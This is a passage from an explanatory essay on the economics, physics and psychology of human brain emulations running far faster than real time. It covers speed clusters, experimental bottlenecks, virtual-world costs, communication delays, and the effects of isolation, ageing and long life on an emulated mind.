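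The comparison also changes speed, numbers and quality together, so it is little help in deciding which of them the owner should buy. A simpler version would give two companies the same total researcher time, one with 4,000 staff for a year and the other with 208,000 equally good staff for a week. Most people would probably expect the first to achieve more. That supports speed over numbers, although part of the reason is that 208,000 strangers would spend most of the week finding out what to do. Copies of people who already knew the project would lose much less time. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume away the risk that a group of very similar copies might miss ideas that a more varied group would find.

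### Why not run everyone at top speed?

If a subjective hour costs the same at every speed up to the top cheap speed, it is hard to see why anyone would run more slowly. Participants in an online discussion of Hanson's ideas raised this objection to his example of a firm with 256 workers and 64 line bosses running at real time. The firm could instead run 16 workers and four line bosses at 16 times real time. They would do the same amount of work, and the chief executive would oversee only four people.

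The smaller firm would also save memory. If storing an em costs as much as computing her at real time, the 320 slow staff cost 640 units per hour and the 20 fast ones cost 340. If memory costs only a tenth as much as computing, the figures are 352 and 322. The fast firm is cheaper in both cases, so Hanson needs some other reason for keeping the workers slow. (A firm that needed 256 different specialists would have one, since no speedup turns 16 translators into people who know 256 languages.)

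One reply is that faster minds have to be closer together to talk comfortably. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times real time have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay in each other's reactions. This distance shrinks in proportion to speed, to about 1.9 kilometres at 8,000 times real time and 15 metres at a million times. An eightfold speedup therefore reduces the area in which an emulation can find people to talk to by a factor of 64. Space near many colleagues would be expensive, and Hanson also expects the hardware in city centres to have a lower maximum speed.

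The critics answer that even an em in a cheap district would have millions of neighbours, and that she could slow down on the rare occasions she needed someone far away. Hanson's defenders reply that a job usually requires particular people rather than whoever is nearby, as when an architect has to talk to the engineer on her own building. Distance is therefore a real drawback of speed for people in large organisations, but much less so for a novelist or a small team that could live on one machine.

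Deadlines are probably a better reason. Most work has to be ready by a certain time, and finishing much earlier brings little benefit. Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks. If it doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold during a project that took a year of thought at real time. At 1,000 times real time, the project would take just under nine hours, and the economy would grow by less than 1 per cent. Running eight times faster still would save nearly eight hours, which might be vital to a firm racing a competitor but would hardly matter to most others.

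The best speed can also depend on the work, as Hanson noted in 1994 of uploads who deal with humans or slow machinery. Colleagues likewise benefit from running at the same speed. If one em runs eight times faster than another, an explanation that takes the slower one ten minutes takes the faster one 80. An em who chose a speed that nobody else used would have this problem with everyone she met, so she would do better to pick a common one.

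For these reasons Hanson expects speeds to form clusters, each about eight times faster than the one below, and 1,000 times human speed to be typical. Most of an em's colleagues would be in her own cluster. When she had to talk to someone in another, the slower of the two could rent faster hardware for the conversation. One reader of his blog pointed out that clusters would matter less if ems mostly wrote to each other, since people can exchange letters without thinking at the same speed.

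The typical figure of 1,000 is much less certain than the clustering. It depends on whether the memory saved by running faster outweighs the drawbacks of living close together and being out of step with colleagues, and nobody has good estimates of either. Hanson also expects the fastest ems to slow down gradually as firms and cities spread over larger areas, because more of their staff would notice delays when talking to each other.

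## How far does a slow outside world hold back a fast mind?

Suppose a project takes ten months, eight for thinking and two for experiments. An emulated researcher running at ten times real time does the thinking in 24 days, but the experiments still take two months, so she finishes in 2.8 months, about 3.6 times as fast. At 1,000 times real time, the thinking takes less than six hours, but the project still takes about two months. By Amdahl's law, speeding up only the thinking can never make this project more than five times as fast, so the first factor of ten provides most of the possible gain.

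The two months of experiments last 167 years on her own clock. She would presumably spend them on other projects, but to keep busy she would need about 250 similar ones under way at once, and enough laboratories to run all their experiments. The supply of laboratories therefore limits how many projects she can finish, and each one still takes at least two months of real time.

### How much of the work is waiting

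An emulated mathematician would need very little from the outside world. She could copy the papers she needs to her own machine, and after that she would mostly think. At 1,000 times real time, a proof that takes a year of thought would take her just under nine hours, though human referees would need much longer to check it.

Even programmers spend a lot of time waiting for computers. In an online discussion of fast minds, a programmer who writes scientific simulations estimates that waiting takes up about 10 per cent of the job, and another in the games industry says 10 to 30 per cent. If those waits stayed the same, no mental speedup could make a programmer work more than 10 times faster if waiting takes up 10 per cent of the job, or 3.3 times faster if it takes up 30 per cent.

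Chemists have to wait for reactions and medical researchers for patients. A new drug usually goes through three phases of clinical trials, starting with small safety tests and ending with large comparisons against existing treatments or a placebo. *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models* (Cho, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports median durations of 7.5, 23.3 and 22.5 months for the three phases, from an analysis of 90,366 trials. The table converts some of these durations to subjective time, with two everyday waits for comparison.

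| Wait | Physical time | Subjective time at 1,000 times real time |
|---|---|---|
| A program compiling | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| A reaction left overnight | 16 hours | 1.8 years |
| Phase 1 trial (median) | 7.5 months | 625 years |
| Phase 3 trial (median) | 22.5 months | 1,900 years |
| Phase 3 cancer trial (mean) | 58.6 months | 4,900 years |

An earlier analysis, *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used data up to 2015 and found longer medians of 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8 years. It put the total time in trials at 5.9 to 7.2 years for most kinds of drug and 13.1 years for cancer drugs. The two studies differ enough that their figures are only a rough guide, but in both, drugs spend years in trials.

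Much of that time has little to do with biology. According to *Age of Data at the Time of Publication of Contemporary Clinical Trials*, the median trial took 26.2 months to enrol its participants. Even when researchers followed patients for only about a month, their data were typically 30.6 months old at publication, counting from the middle of data collection. With more than a year of follow-up, the figure was only 40.1 months.

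Paperwork adds to the delay. *Analysis of Paediatric Clinical Trial Characteristics and Activity Over 23 Years* reports on trials at a single French research centre. Trials there started an average of 6.3 months after ethical approval, and the first child joined an average of 4.3 months after that. After the last participant's last visit, the sponsor took an average of 9.6 months to close the trial.

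Fast administrators could remove many of those months, and recruiting at more hospitals would fill a trial sooner. Neither would shorten the wait in a trial that measures five-year survival.

### Can thought replace experiments?

The writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence alone can solve such problems. His post *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, criticises a scenario in which a new AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a nanotechnology device.

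Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all existing research and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Collecting them takes days, months or years, and nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. He adds that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles. He is writing about smarter minds, but his argument applies at least as well to an emulation that is only faster.

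Kelly is surely right that some questions need new data, but it is harder to know how much people could still learn from the data they have. DeepMind's AlphaFold program, for example, can now predict the shapes of many proteins quickly and accurately, but it learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, so he disagrees with the optimists mostly about the size of the speedup.

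A fast researcher could use her extra thinking time to choose better experiments. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds in a plant extract kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing the compounds one by one could take 999 weeks, or about 19 years. If she tests half of the remaining candidates together each time, she finds the right one in ten weeks, since ten halvings can pick out one compound from 1,024. In general, if each test has k possible outcomes and there are N equally likely explanations, the number of rounds r she needs to be sure of the answer is at least

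r ≥ log N / log k

More thought can bring her down to this minimum, but she can go below it only if she rules out some of the explanations in advance or designs a test with more outcomes. With 1,000 dishes, for example, she could test every compound separately in the same week.

Shortening the experiments can also raise the speedup above fivefold. Suppose the researcher with the ten-month project did ten times as much thinking and, as a result, halved the time her experiments took. At 1,000 times real time, she would finish in about 33 days, nine times faster than the original project. The extra thinking would make the computing cost about ten times as much.

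Drug development has plenty of room for better choices. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* puts the chance that a drug programme entering trials ends in approval at about 14 per cent, so choosing the right drug at the start could save more work than speeding up any one trial. By a different method of counting, cancer programmes that selected patients by a biomarker, such as a mutation in the tumour, succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for the others. Drugs with a known biomarker may do better for other reasons, since this comparison was not an experiment, but it fits the idea that understanding a disease before the trial begins can prevent many failed trials.

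Cho and colleagues also describe trial designs that save time. Researchers can test several drugs at once and compare them all with the same control group. For some infectious diseases, they can deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the disease instead of waiting for them to catch it. People thinking at ordinary speed came up with these designs, so there are probably more to find.

Another way to save time is to simulate the experiment. Kelly accepts that scientists will run very fast simulations of cells, but points out that they will still have to check the models against real cells, which live at the usual pace. Simulation works best when scientists know the underlying rules and only the consequences are hard to calculate, as with air flowing over a wing. A simulated cell would contain only mechanisms that somebody had already discovered or guessed.

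Even when the rules are known, applying them can take a lot of computation. Chemists have simulated molecules since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then. The work is still hard because the amount of calculation grows faster than the number of atoms. With the fastest and least accurate methods, simulating ten times as many atoms takes about 100 times as much calculation.

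Smaller apparatus can also make some experiments faster. The time a substance takes to diffuse across a drop of liquid grows with the square of the drop's width, so crossing a drop a tenth as wide takes a hundredth of the time. Small samples also heat and cool more quickly. Geneticists can save time by studying flies, which breed much faster than mice. These methods don't help much when the slow step is a chemical reaction whose speed depends on temperature rather than size, or when the question is about human bodies.

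### When computers are slow too

A researcher who replaces experiments with simulations will have to wait for computers instead. An online essay from around 2010 considers a researcher whose mind runs a million times faster than real time, on hardware that imitates the brain's circuits directly. An ordinary processor ticks about a billion times a second, so she would experience only about a thousand ticks in each subjective second. Compiling even a simple program might take her a subjective year, or about 30 seconds of physical time. Graphics processors couldn't draw the 60 million pictures a second she would need to see smooth motion, so she would be in a dark room with a very slow text terminal.

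According to the essay, she would do poorly at engineering and very well at reading and writing. A fast internet connection would seem as slow to her as a dial-up modem, but it could still deliver text. She could master psychology, religious history and marketing, write a new book every 30 seconds, and use what she had learned to influence people.

The problem is much milder at 1,000 times real time. If a processor ticks f times a second and an emulation runs at speed factor s, the emulation gets f/s ticks per subjective second. For a 3-gigahertz processor, that is 3 million. Home computers ran at about that rate around 1980, and people wrote useful software on them even though they did much less with each tick.

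Readers of the essay also suggested using more computers. Drawing pictures divides easily among processors, so a manufacturer that could build the fast brain could probably build graphics hardware to match. A programmer could write a hundred separate parts of a project and compile them all at the same time. At a million times real time, though, the results would come back a subjective year later, when she might have forgotten how the code worked. To avoid this, she could first write a compiler that splits its work among many processors. Even if that took 100,000 subjective years, only about five weeks of physical time would pass. Hanson similarly expects that, because a single device can run only so fast, em programmers would turn to parallel software and largely stop using programs whose steps must run in order.

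Some programs can't avoid those steps. A weather simulation has to calculate today's weather before tomorrow's, and after a certain point extra processors don't shorten each step. The fast brain's hardware might not help either, because a machine designed to pass spikes between neurons could be bad at other calculations. One commenter in another discussion estimates that chips designed for a particular simulation typically make it about ten times faster, which would shorten a subjective year's wait to about five weeks.

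The essay may be too pessimistic because it combines a very fast brain with the ordinary computers of its day. A digital emulation couldn't run that fast on gigahertz processors, so anyone who could build one would have much faster circuits, which other programs could probably use too.

### Hearing and seeing at 1,000 times real time

To an emulation running at 1,000 times real time, one second of speech lasts almost 17 minutes, and she wouldn't hear it as sound at all. Most of the frequencies in a human voice are between roughly 100 and 8,000 hertz. For her they would fall to between 0.1 and 8 hertz, below the about 20 hertz at which people begin to hear a tone.

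Video has the same problem. A 60-hertz screen would show her a new picture only every 17 subjective seconds. To give her 30 pictures per subjective second, a camera would have to take 30,000 per physical second, exposing each for at most 33 microseconds.

A computer can solve part of the problem by recording incoming messages. It records a caller's one-minute message and plays it back 1,000 times faster, so the emulation hears a normal voice for one subjective minute. She still has to wait almost 17 subjective hours for the caller to finish speaking, but she can work on other things or sleep in the meantime. The computer then records her reply and slows it down for the caller.

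Conversation would still be awkward. A ten-minute phone call would take her a subjective week, with a long gap after each of her remarks. She could treat it as an exchange of letters, or run at real time until the call was over. Running at real time would make the call feel normal to her, but she would lose the week of thinking she could have done in those ten physical minutes.

Stored input doesn't work when what she senses depends on what she does. When she turns her head, the picture has to change at once, and when she closes her hand on a cup, she has to feel the cup before she squeezes too hard. A recording can't respond to her movements and the physical world responds too slowly, so she needs a virtual body in a virtual world that runs at her speed.

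### What a virtual world would cost

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred teraflops, where one teraflop is a trillion operations a second. This assumes that the emulation runs in real time. They note that a slower one would need proportionally less, and by the same reasoning a faster one would need proportionally more. The table uses 500 teraflops for the environment and their figure of about 100 teraflops for a detailed body, and compares these with their estimate for a brain of simple spiking neurons.

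| Operations per second | Real time | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^20 |
| Body | 10^14 | 10^17 | 10^20 |
| Brain | 10^18 | 10^21 | 10^24 |

At 1,000 times real time, the environment alone would need almost a quarter of the LineShine supercomputer's ranked performance, while the brain would need about 450 LineShines. The body and environment together add only 0.06 per cent to the computing power needed, and that percentage is the same at every speed.

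Most of the computing power needed to simulate an environment goes to vision. The roadmap cites an estimate of 518 to 1,037 teraflops for photorealistic pictures at 30 a second, but suggests that this may be too high, because a program needs to draw fine detail only where the eye is looking. Simulating sound in a room two metres on each side takes up to 16 teraflops. Programmers can also make the simulation less exact, since people overlook a 20 per cent change in an object's length when they aren't paying attention to it. Sandberg and Bostrom think an ordinary game engine might be enough for testing an emulation, and expect that a convincing world might be necessary only for an emulated person's long-term well-being.

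Finishing each update of the simulated surroundings on time could be harder than handling the total amount of calculation. Realistic touch may need about 1,000 updates per subjective second, so at 1,000 times real time each update has to finish in 1 microsecond. A graphics processor needs 2.5 microseconds to launch a task, which would limit touch to about 400 times real time. But the emulated brain needs even more frequent updates. If it advances in 0.1-millisecond steps, it needs ten steps for each update of touch and more than 300 for each new picture. Hardware fast enough to run those steps could therefore probably update the surroundings in time too.

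Simulating other people takes much more computing than simulating scenery. Hanson expects that ems usually couldn't afford virtual worlds with intelligent artificial characters. A convincing companion might need about as much computing as another em, so inviting a real em would make more sense.

Researchers have already built fast virtual worlds on a very small scale. Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture*, describe neural networks on an analogue chip whose neurons run about 1,000 times faster than biological ones. Researchers can't easily slow or pause these neurons, so any virtual world connected to them must run equally fast. In one experiment, a small processor on the same chip simulated a version of the video game Pong while the network learned to position the paddle. In another, the network reliably steered a virtual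 insect back to its starting point after a random journey. Both worlds ran at the network's speed, but they contained little more than a ball or an insect's position.

### How far apart two fast minds can talk

Two fast minds can share a virtual room from computers in different places if signals travel between them quickly enough. People notice fairly short delays in conversation. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), a blog post on AI reaction times, says that natural conversation switches about 5 to 10 times a second, and describes voice assistants that take 0.5 to 1 second to respond as frustrating. A subjective round trip of 0.2 seconds is therefore a reasonable limit.

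At speed factor s, a subjective delay τ lasts only τ/s in physical time, and the signal has to travel both ways. If it moves at speed v, the greatest comfortable distance is

d = vτ / 2s

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so for a delay of 0.2 seconds, d is 20,000 kilometres divided by s.

| Speed factor | Greatest comfortable distance | Subjective round trip to the far side of the Earth |
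|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 km | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 20 km | 3.3 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 m | 2.3 days |

Two people can just about talk comfortably from opposite sides of the planet, but emulations running at 1,000 times real time would need to be in the same city. Hanson's figure of 15 kilometres is close to this, and would follow from a round trip at the full speed of light that the emulations experience as 0.1 seconds.

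These distances leave out switch delays. LineShine's 1.07 microseconds per hop is about a subjective millisecond at 1,000 times real time, which is too short to notice, but more than a subjective second at a million times. At that speed, two emulations in neighbouring cabinets would have a longer delay than the voice assistants, so the 20-metre figure is realistic only with much faster switches.

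*Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* suggests that such delays could break a society of fast uploads into smaller ones, and mentions Ferdinand Magellan's expedition, which was out of touch for three years. Delays on Earth seem much too short for that, even at a million times real time. A reply in 2.3 subjective days is faster than most letters before the telegraph, and large countries held together with slower post. Delays between planets are much longer. A signal takes about six minutes to reach Mars and return when the planet is closest, which is about four subjective days at 1,000 times real time and more than 11 years at a million.

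Moving physical things is slower still. For an em running at 1,000 times real time, a courier's half-hour trip across a city takes about three subjective weeks. Hanson therefore expects ems at this speed to make goods very close to where they need them and to have little interest in space travel.

### Smaller bodies for faster minds

An emulation that works in the physical world needs a body that can keep up with her. Hanson argues on his blog Overcoming Bias that the best reaction time for a mind depends on what it controls. Small movable parts of the human body have natural periods of a fraction of a second, like short pendulums or springs, and human reactions take about as long. Reacting faster would sometimes be useful, but he thinks it would not be worth it.

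Smaller limbs have proportionally shorter periods, so Hanson matched his 7-millimetre upload with a brain running 260 times faster than real time. By the same rule, an emulation running 1,000 times faster than real time would suit a body a little under 2 millimetres tall.

Hanson notes that gravity would seem weaker and winds stronger to someone that small. A person 1.8 metres tall takes about 0.6 seconds to fall her own height. At 1.8 millimetres tall, she would take 0.019 seconds, which is 19 subjective seconds at this speed, as if gravity were 1,000 times weaker. Wind force depends on her surface area, which shrinks less than her weight does, so the same breeze would push her 1,000 times harder relative to her weight.

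Her steps would be a thousandth as long but a thousand times as frequent, so she would still walk at ordinary human speed if she could keep her feet on the ground. A 50-metre corridor would take her about ten subjective hours. No existing technology could fit her brain in her head, so it would have to control the body from a nearby computer, and the limits on conversation distance would apply to her movements too.

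Schreiber and colleagues faced a simple version of this problem when they connected their fast chip to a robot arm with two motors that moves a light sensor across a screen. To make the arm respond quickly enough, they had to make its moving parts as light as possible, and therefore simple. They suggest tasks such as following a moving dot, but the paper doesn't report how well the robot performed them.

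This approach has limits. At a million times real time, the matching body would be about 2 micrometres tall, the size of a bacterium, and nobody knows how to build a humanoid robot that small. A tiny body also wouldn't help with big objects. A load hanging from 25 metres of crane cable swings back and forth once every ten seconds, regardless of who operates the crane. An emulated operator would gain almost nothing from reacting in a fifth of a millisecond, and could probably keep the load steady while running slower than a human.

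## Would a person running a thousand times faster stay psychologically human?

Speed alone would not change a person's psychology. If her friends and surroundings were sped up equally, she would get angry, bored or homesick over the same things and after the same number of subjective hours. Anything that made her less human would have to build up over time.

She might gradually lose touch with everyone who runs more slowly, and she might live for a very long time between one outside date and the next.

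| What happens outside | Time that passes for her at 1,000 times real time |
|---|---|
| A friend sleeps for eight hours | 11 months |
| A friend goes away for the weekend | 5.5 years |
| A friend takes a two-week holiday | 38 years |
| A month goes by | 83 years |
| A year goes by | 1,000 years |

When the friend returns after two weeks away, the emulation has lived through the equivalent of a whole career and may need a moment to remember who the friend is. She could avoid this by slowing down or pausing while the friend was away, but then she would lose the extra time that made the speed worth having.

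### Being alone at high speed

An emulation with no companions running at her speed would be in something like solitary confinement between messages. The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules (2015) define solitary confinement as at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact, and forbid more than 15 days of it in a row. At 1,000 times real time, she would pass that limit in under 22 minutes of real time, and an hour without messages would be about six weeks alone for her.

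Evidence on what isolation does to people comes mostly from prisons. *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and "Supermax" Confinement* (2003) reports the psychologist Craig Haney's interviews with 100 randomly chosen men in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay prison in California. Of these, 91 per cent reported anxiety, 84 per cent confused thinking, 41 per cent hallucinations and 27 per cent suicidal thoughts. The figures can't show how many of the men had the same symptoms before they arrived.

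*A Longitudinal Study of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2013) followed 247 male prisoners in Colorado for a year. Some lived in isolation and others in ordinary prisons or a psychiatric one, and they repeatedly filled in questionnaires about their symptoms. Most of the isolated men stayed about the same, some improved, and on average the group did not get steadily worse. Critics reply that many men in the comparison groups also spent time in isolation during the year, and that prisoners have reasons to hide symptoms from a study run with the prison system's help.

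Records of behaviour avoid the second problem. *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates* (Kaba, Lewis and colleagues, 2014) examined 244,699 stays in New York City's jails. The 7.3 per cent of stays that included any solitary confinement accounted for 53.3 per cent of all acts of self-harm. Part of the gap arises because jails isolate people who are already troubled, and because some prisoners hurt themselves to get out of isolation. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these numbers that solitude is safe for everyone.

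A lone emulation would be better off than these prisoners in several ways. She could have a library, a virtual coastline to walk along and no guards to fear, and she might be able to pause herself when she had had enough. The danger is how long her solitude could last. Very few people have lived alone for decades, and those who have usually chose to. Christopher Knight spent 27 years in the woods of Maine, barely speaking to anyone, until his arrest for burglary in 2013. He could still hold a conversation afterwards, though he found company difficult. But he is only one man, and he wanted to be alone, so his case is weak evidence of how an emulation would cope with solitude she hadn't chosen.

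### A small crew at the same speed

An emulation with fast companions is more like a crew member at a polar station. In *Psychological effects of polar expeditions* (2008), Palinkas and Suedfeld report that people who spend long periods at such stations often sleep badly, feel low, think less clearly and quarrel. About 5 per cent meet the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. Many also come away feeling healthier and more self-reliant. Because stations screen their applicants, the 5 per cent figure probably understates the risk for people in general.

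Stahn, Gunga and colleagues (2019), in *Brain Changes in Response to Long-Duration Antarctic Expeditions*, scanned nine people before and after 14 months at a German station. The dentate gyrus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories, shrank by about 7 per cent relative to a comparison group. The sample was small, and the study can't separate the effects of isolation from those of darkness and monotonous surroundings. A virtual world could easily supply daylight and a change of scenery, but new people less easily.

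The longest test of a sealed crew was Mars-500, which ended in 2011. Six men spent 520 days in windowless modules in Moscow, simulating a flight to Mars and back. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars*, gave them weekly questionnaires. Two of the six reported no real distress at any point. Two others accounted for 85 per cent of the conflicts the crew reported, and one man had symptoms of depression in up to 93 per cent of the weeks.

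The crew reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another. The organisers delayed messages between the two to simulate the distance to Mars, but mission control also gave the orders, so nobody can say how much of the conflict came from slow communication. Still, a fast team with slow managers would be in a similar position, waiting a long time for instructions from people who hadn't shared the team's last several months.

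These studies are all short by an emulation's standards. At 1,000 times real time, she would live through a period as long as Mars-500 in twelve and a half hours.

For longer periods, the best evidence comes from isolated communities that have lasted for many generations. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives the usual size of a forager band as 20 to 50 people and of a farming village as 500 to 2,000. Those people were psychologically human, and most met few outsiders. In 1961 a volcano forced the 264 inhabitants of Tristan da Cunha, an island in the South Atlantic, to move to England. They could have stayed there, but nearly all the adults voted to go home.

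A few hundred companions are probably enough, and a few dozen may be. But someone has to pay to run them, and fifty people at 1,000 times real time need as much computing as 50,000 at real time. Hanson expects fast ems to live in teams whose members work, socialise and retire together. That would solve loneliness in an economy full of ems, but the first fast emulation might have no companions.

### Do minds stiffen with experience?

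Even if she has company, living for so long might change her. Hanson thinks that experience makes minds less flexible, whatever condition the body is in. In a talk on his book, he compares this to the way old software "rots", becoming fragile and hard to change as programmers adapt it to one set of circumstances after another. People, he argues, start out with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and end up with crystallised intelligence, the knowledge they have built up, but learn fewer new things.

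He concludes that an em would have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century. He gives that figure both in the talk and to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, although elsewhere he allows a few centuries. Slightly younger versions of the same person, with more up-to-date training, would then replace her. She could afford to retire by slowing down, say to 1 per cent of her working speed. For an em working at 1,000 times real time, that subjective century would last about five weeks of physical time, and retirement would mean running at ten times real time. She would still be fast by human standards, but her old colleagues would live through 100 days for each of hers.

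The computer scientist Daniel Lemire generalized Hanson's conjecture into a law that any software system, including an advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile over time. But Lemire (2015) also suggests an economic explanation for why people become less flexible with age, which is that those who already earn a good living from what they know have less to gain by learning something else. A 55-year-old tax lawyer who won't learn to program may be able to learn but have little reason to.

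Hanson's critics also doubt that a brain has much in common with old software. In an email exchange in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) compared the brain to tangled code whose original source nobody has. Rafal Smigrodzki answered that ems would be a very different kind of software from today's, and that such analogies are tricky. On Overcoming Bias, a commenter points out that muscle and liver cells also decline with age, though their tasks never change, and asks why the brain should need a special explanation. Another mentions the old observation that outdated scientific theories disappear only when their supporters die, which biological ageing doesn't easily explain.

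That observation has a partly social explanation. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to research fields after the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. Papers by the scientists' collaborators fell sharply, while papers by outsiders rose by about 8 per cent. The outsiders seem to have been reluctant to enter a field while its star was alive. An ageless emulation with a high reputation could deter outsiders from her field for centuries, even if her own mind stayed flexible.

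### Ageing bodies and ageing experience

Evidence from ordinary old people can't settle whether Hanson is right, because their brains have been wearing out while they gained experience. An emulation starts from the state of a brain at one moment. Unless its programmers chose to simulate dying cells and hardening arteries, only experience would change it after that.

Some of the best data come from the psychologist K. Warner Schaie. Earlier studies had compared people of different ages at a single date, which confuses ageing with differences in schooling between generations. Macmillan's *The Aging Brain* explains that Schaie began testing adults in Seattle in 1956, then retested them and added a new group every seven years. Macmillan's *What is Adult Intelligence?* reports that differences due to age between 25 and 60 are very small on all five abilities he measured. Paul Baltes, who tested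 hundreds of older people in Berlin, found that every ability declined only at 80.

This is weak evidence against Hanson's theory. Between 25 and 60, people accumulate 35 years of experience and some bodily wear, and the two together hardly affect their average scores. Unless some hidden benefit cancels it out, the damage from experience alone must be small over that period. But the tests measure things like vocabulary and reasoning, not whether an engineer would give up a method she has used for thirty years, which is closer to what Hanson means by flexibility. The evidence also covers only 35 years, which an emulation at this speed would live through in less than two weeks of physical time.

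Other evidence fits his distinction between two kinds of intelligence better. Association for Psychological Science's *Older Workers Possess Unique Cognitive Strengths* reports that fluid intelligence peaks at around 20 and crystallised skills often peak after 40. In four studies that Macmillan's *Stability or Change?* describes, people in their fifties, sixties and seventies did best when given 15 minutes to complete a New York Times crossword. If an emulation kept a young brain's reasoning while her vocabulary went on growing, she might be very good at tasks like this at the age of 200.

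More knowledge can itself slow a person down. In *The Myth of Cognitive Decline*, Ramscar, Hendrix and colleagues (2014) trained computer models on different amounts of reading. The models trained on more text were slower to pick out a word, much as older people are, because they had more words to choose from, although nothing in them had aged. On this account, some of what looks like decline comes from knowing a lot, and this would still affect an emulation.

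Artificial neural networks offer a more direct test. One commenter on Overcoming Bias claimed that they improve with task after task instead of rotting, but later work partly supports Hanson. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish two kinds of picture, then another two, and so on. In one set-up, its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. The network had no cells to wear out, so its history of learning must have caused the decline. However, when a very small share of the least-used units was repeatedly reset, the network went on learning well. Brains prune and regrow their own connections, so they may already have some similar protection.

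Hanson's retirement age is also odd because a fast em's world would change slowly. If the em economy doubled every month, it would double once every 83 subjective years for an em running at 1,000 times real time. Our economy doubles about every 15 years, so a person with a 40-year career works through nearly three doublings, while an em with a 100-year career would work through little more than one. Hanson says that ems at this speed wouldn't need much retraining. An em in such a slowly changing world has less need to be flexible, and competition from younger copies forces it to retire. Without such competitors, a fast em might work for much longer.

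### Personality over a lifetime and beyond

Old people differ from young ones in character as well as ability. *Patterns of Mean-Level Change in Personality Traits Across the Life Course* (Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer, 2006) combined results from 92 groups of people tested more than once. On average, people became more conscientious and emotionally stable, especially between 20 and 40. Openness to new experience rose in adolescence and fell in old age.

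Hanson expects older ems to prefer peace to excitement, to lie less, and to be calmer, more agreeable and more conscientious. This mostly agrees with these results. He also expects them to be more open, which doesn't match the results, at least for old people, and seems hard to reconcile with his view that older ems' minds become less flexible.

Averages can hide a lot of change in individuals. Psychologists measure this by checking whether the people who scored highest on a trait still do so years later. A correlation of 1 means that everyone has kept their place, and 0 means that the first result is no help in predicting the second. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits from Childhood to Old Age*, found a correlation of about 0.74 over roughly seven years for people between 50 and 70. If the changes in each period were independent of one another,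 they would compound, and after T years the correlation would be

r(T) = 0.74^(T/6.7)

This comes to about 0.11 after 50 years and 0.03 after 80. At a thousand times real time, 80 years pass in about a physical month, so by the end of that month an emulation's personality would bear almost no relation to her original one.

The formula seems too pessimistic. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the personality tests of 1,795 Americans in high school with their results 50 years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after a correction for measurement error. That is at least twice what compounding predicts, even though teenagers change faster than adults, so people probably have a stable core. But a smaller Scottish study, *Personality stability from age 14 to age 77 years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016), found no significant simple correlation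 for any trait between teachers' ratings of 174 children and the ratings that the children themselves and their acquaintances gave 63 years later. Different people did the rating at the two ages, though, which would hide some real stability.

Nobody knows what happens after that. The stable core may last as long as the brain does, because genes and early development helped form it, and an emulation would inherit their results. It might instead wear away too slowly to show up in a study of one lifetime.

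### Would she get bored?

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a long enough life would become unbearable for anyone with a recognisable character. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its title from a Karel Čapek play about Elina Makropulos, who is 342 years old. An elixir of life has kept her at 42 for three centuries. Everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies. An emulation run from birth at 1,000 times real time would reach a subjective age of 342 in about four months.

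Williams distinguishes desires that assume one will be alive, such as wanting a comfortable chair tomorrow, from desires that give a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a symphony or see a daughter grow up. He calls the second kind categorical desires. He argues that an endless life would be worth having only if it remained recognisably one's own and kept satisfying desires of this kind.

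Bernard Williams thinks no one could live for ever and keep finding things that matter to her while remaining someone her original self has reason to care about. If the character of Elina Makropulos, his example, stays the same, everything that could matter to a woman like her will eventually have happened already. If her character keeps changing, new things can matter to her, but it becomes unclear why the original Elina should care about this later stranger's pleasures.

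In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), John Martin Fischer replies that Williams has the wrong sort of pleasure in mind. Some pleasures exhaust themselves, and a person who climbs a mountain to prove that she can has no reason to do it again. Others are repeatable, such as good food, music, sex and prayer, which people enjoy again after a suitable interval. A person with a varied enough life could keep returning to these indefinitely. Fischer also thinks a change of character is less threatening than Williams supposes. A woman of 20 can look forward to being 60, although she knows she will want different things by then, if she gets there by steps she can understand.

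Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality Without Boredom*, distinguish boredom with a particular task from boredom with life in general. They find little evidence that people become bored with life because they have satisfied their desires. If that boredom comes from temperament or depression instead, treatment would have been a better answer to Elina's boredom than death.

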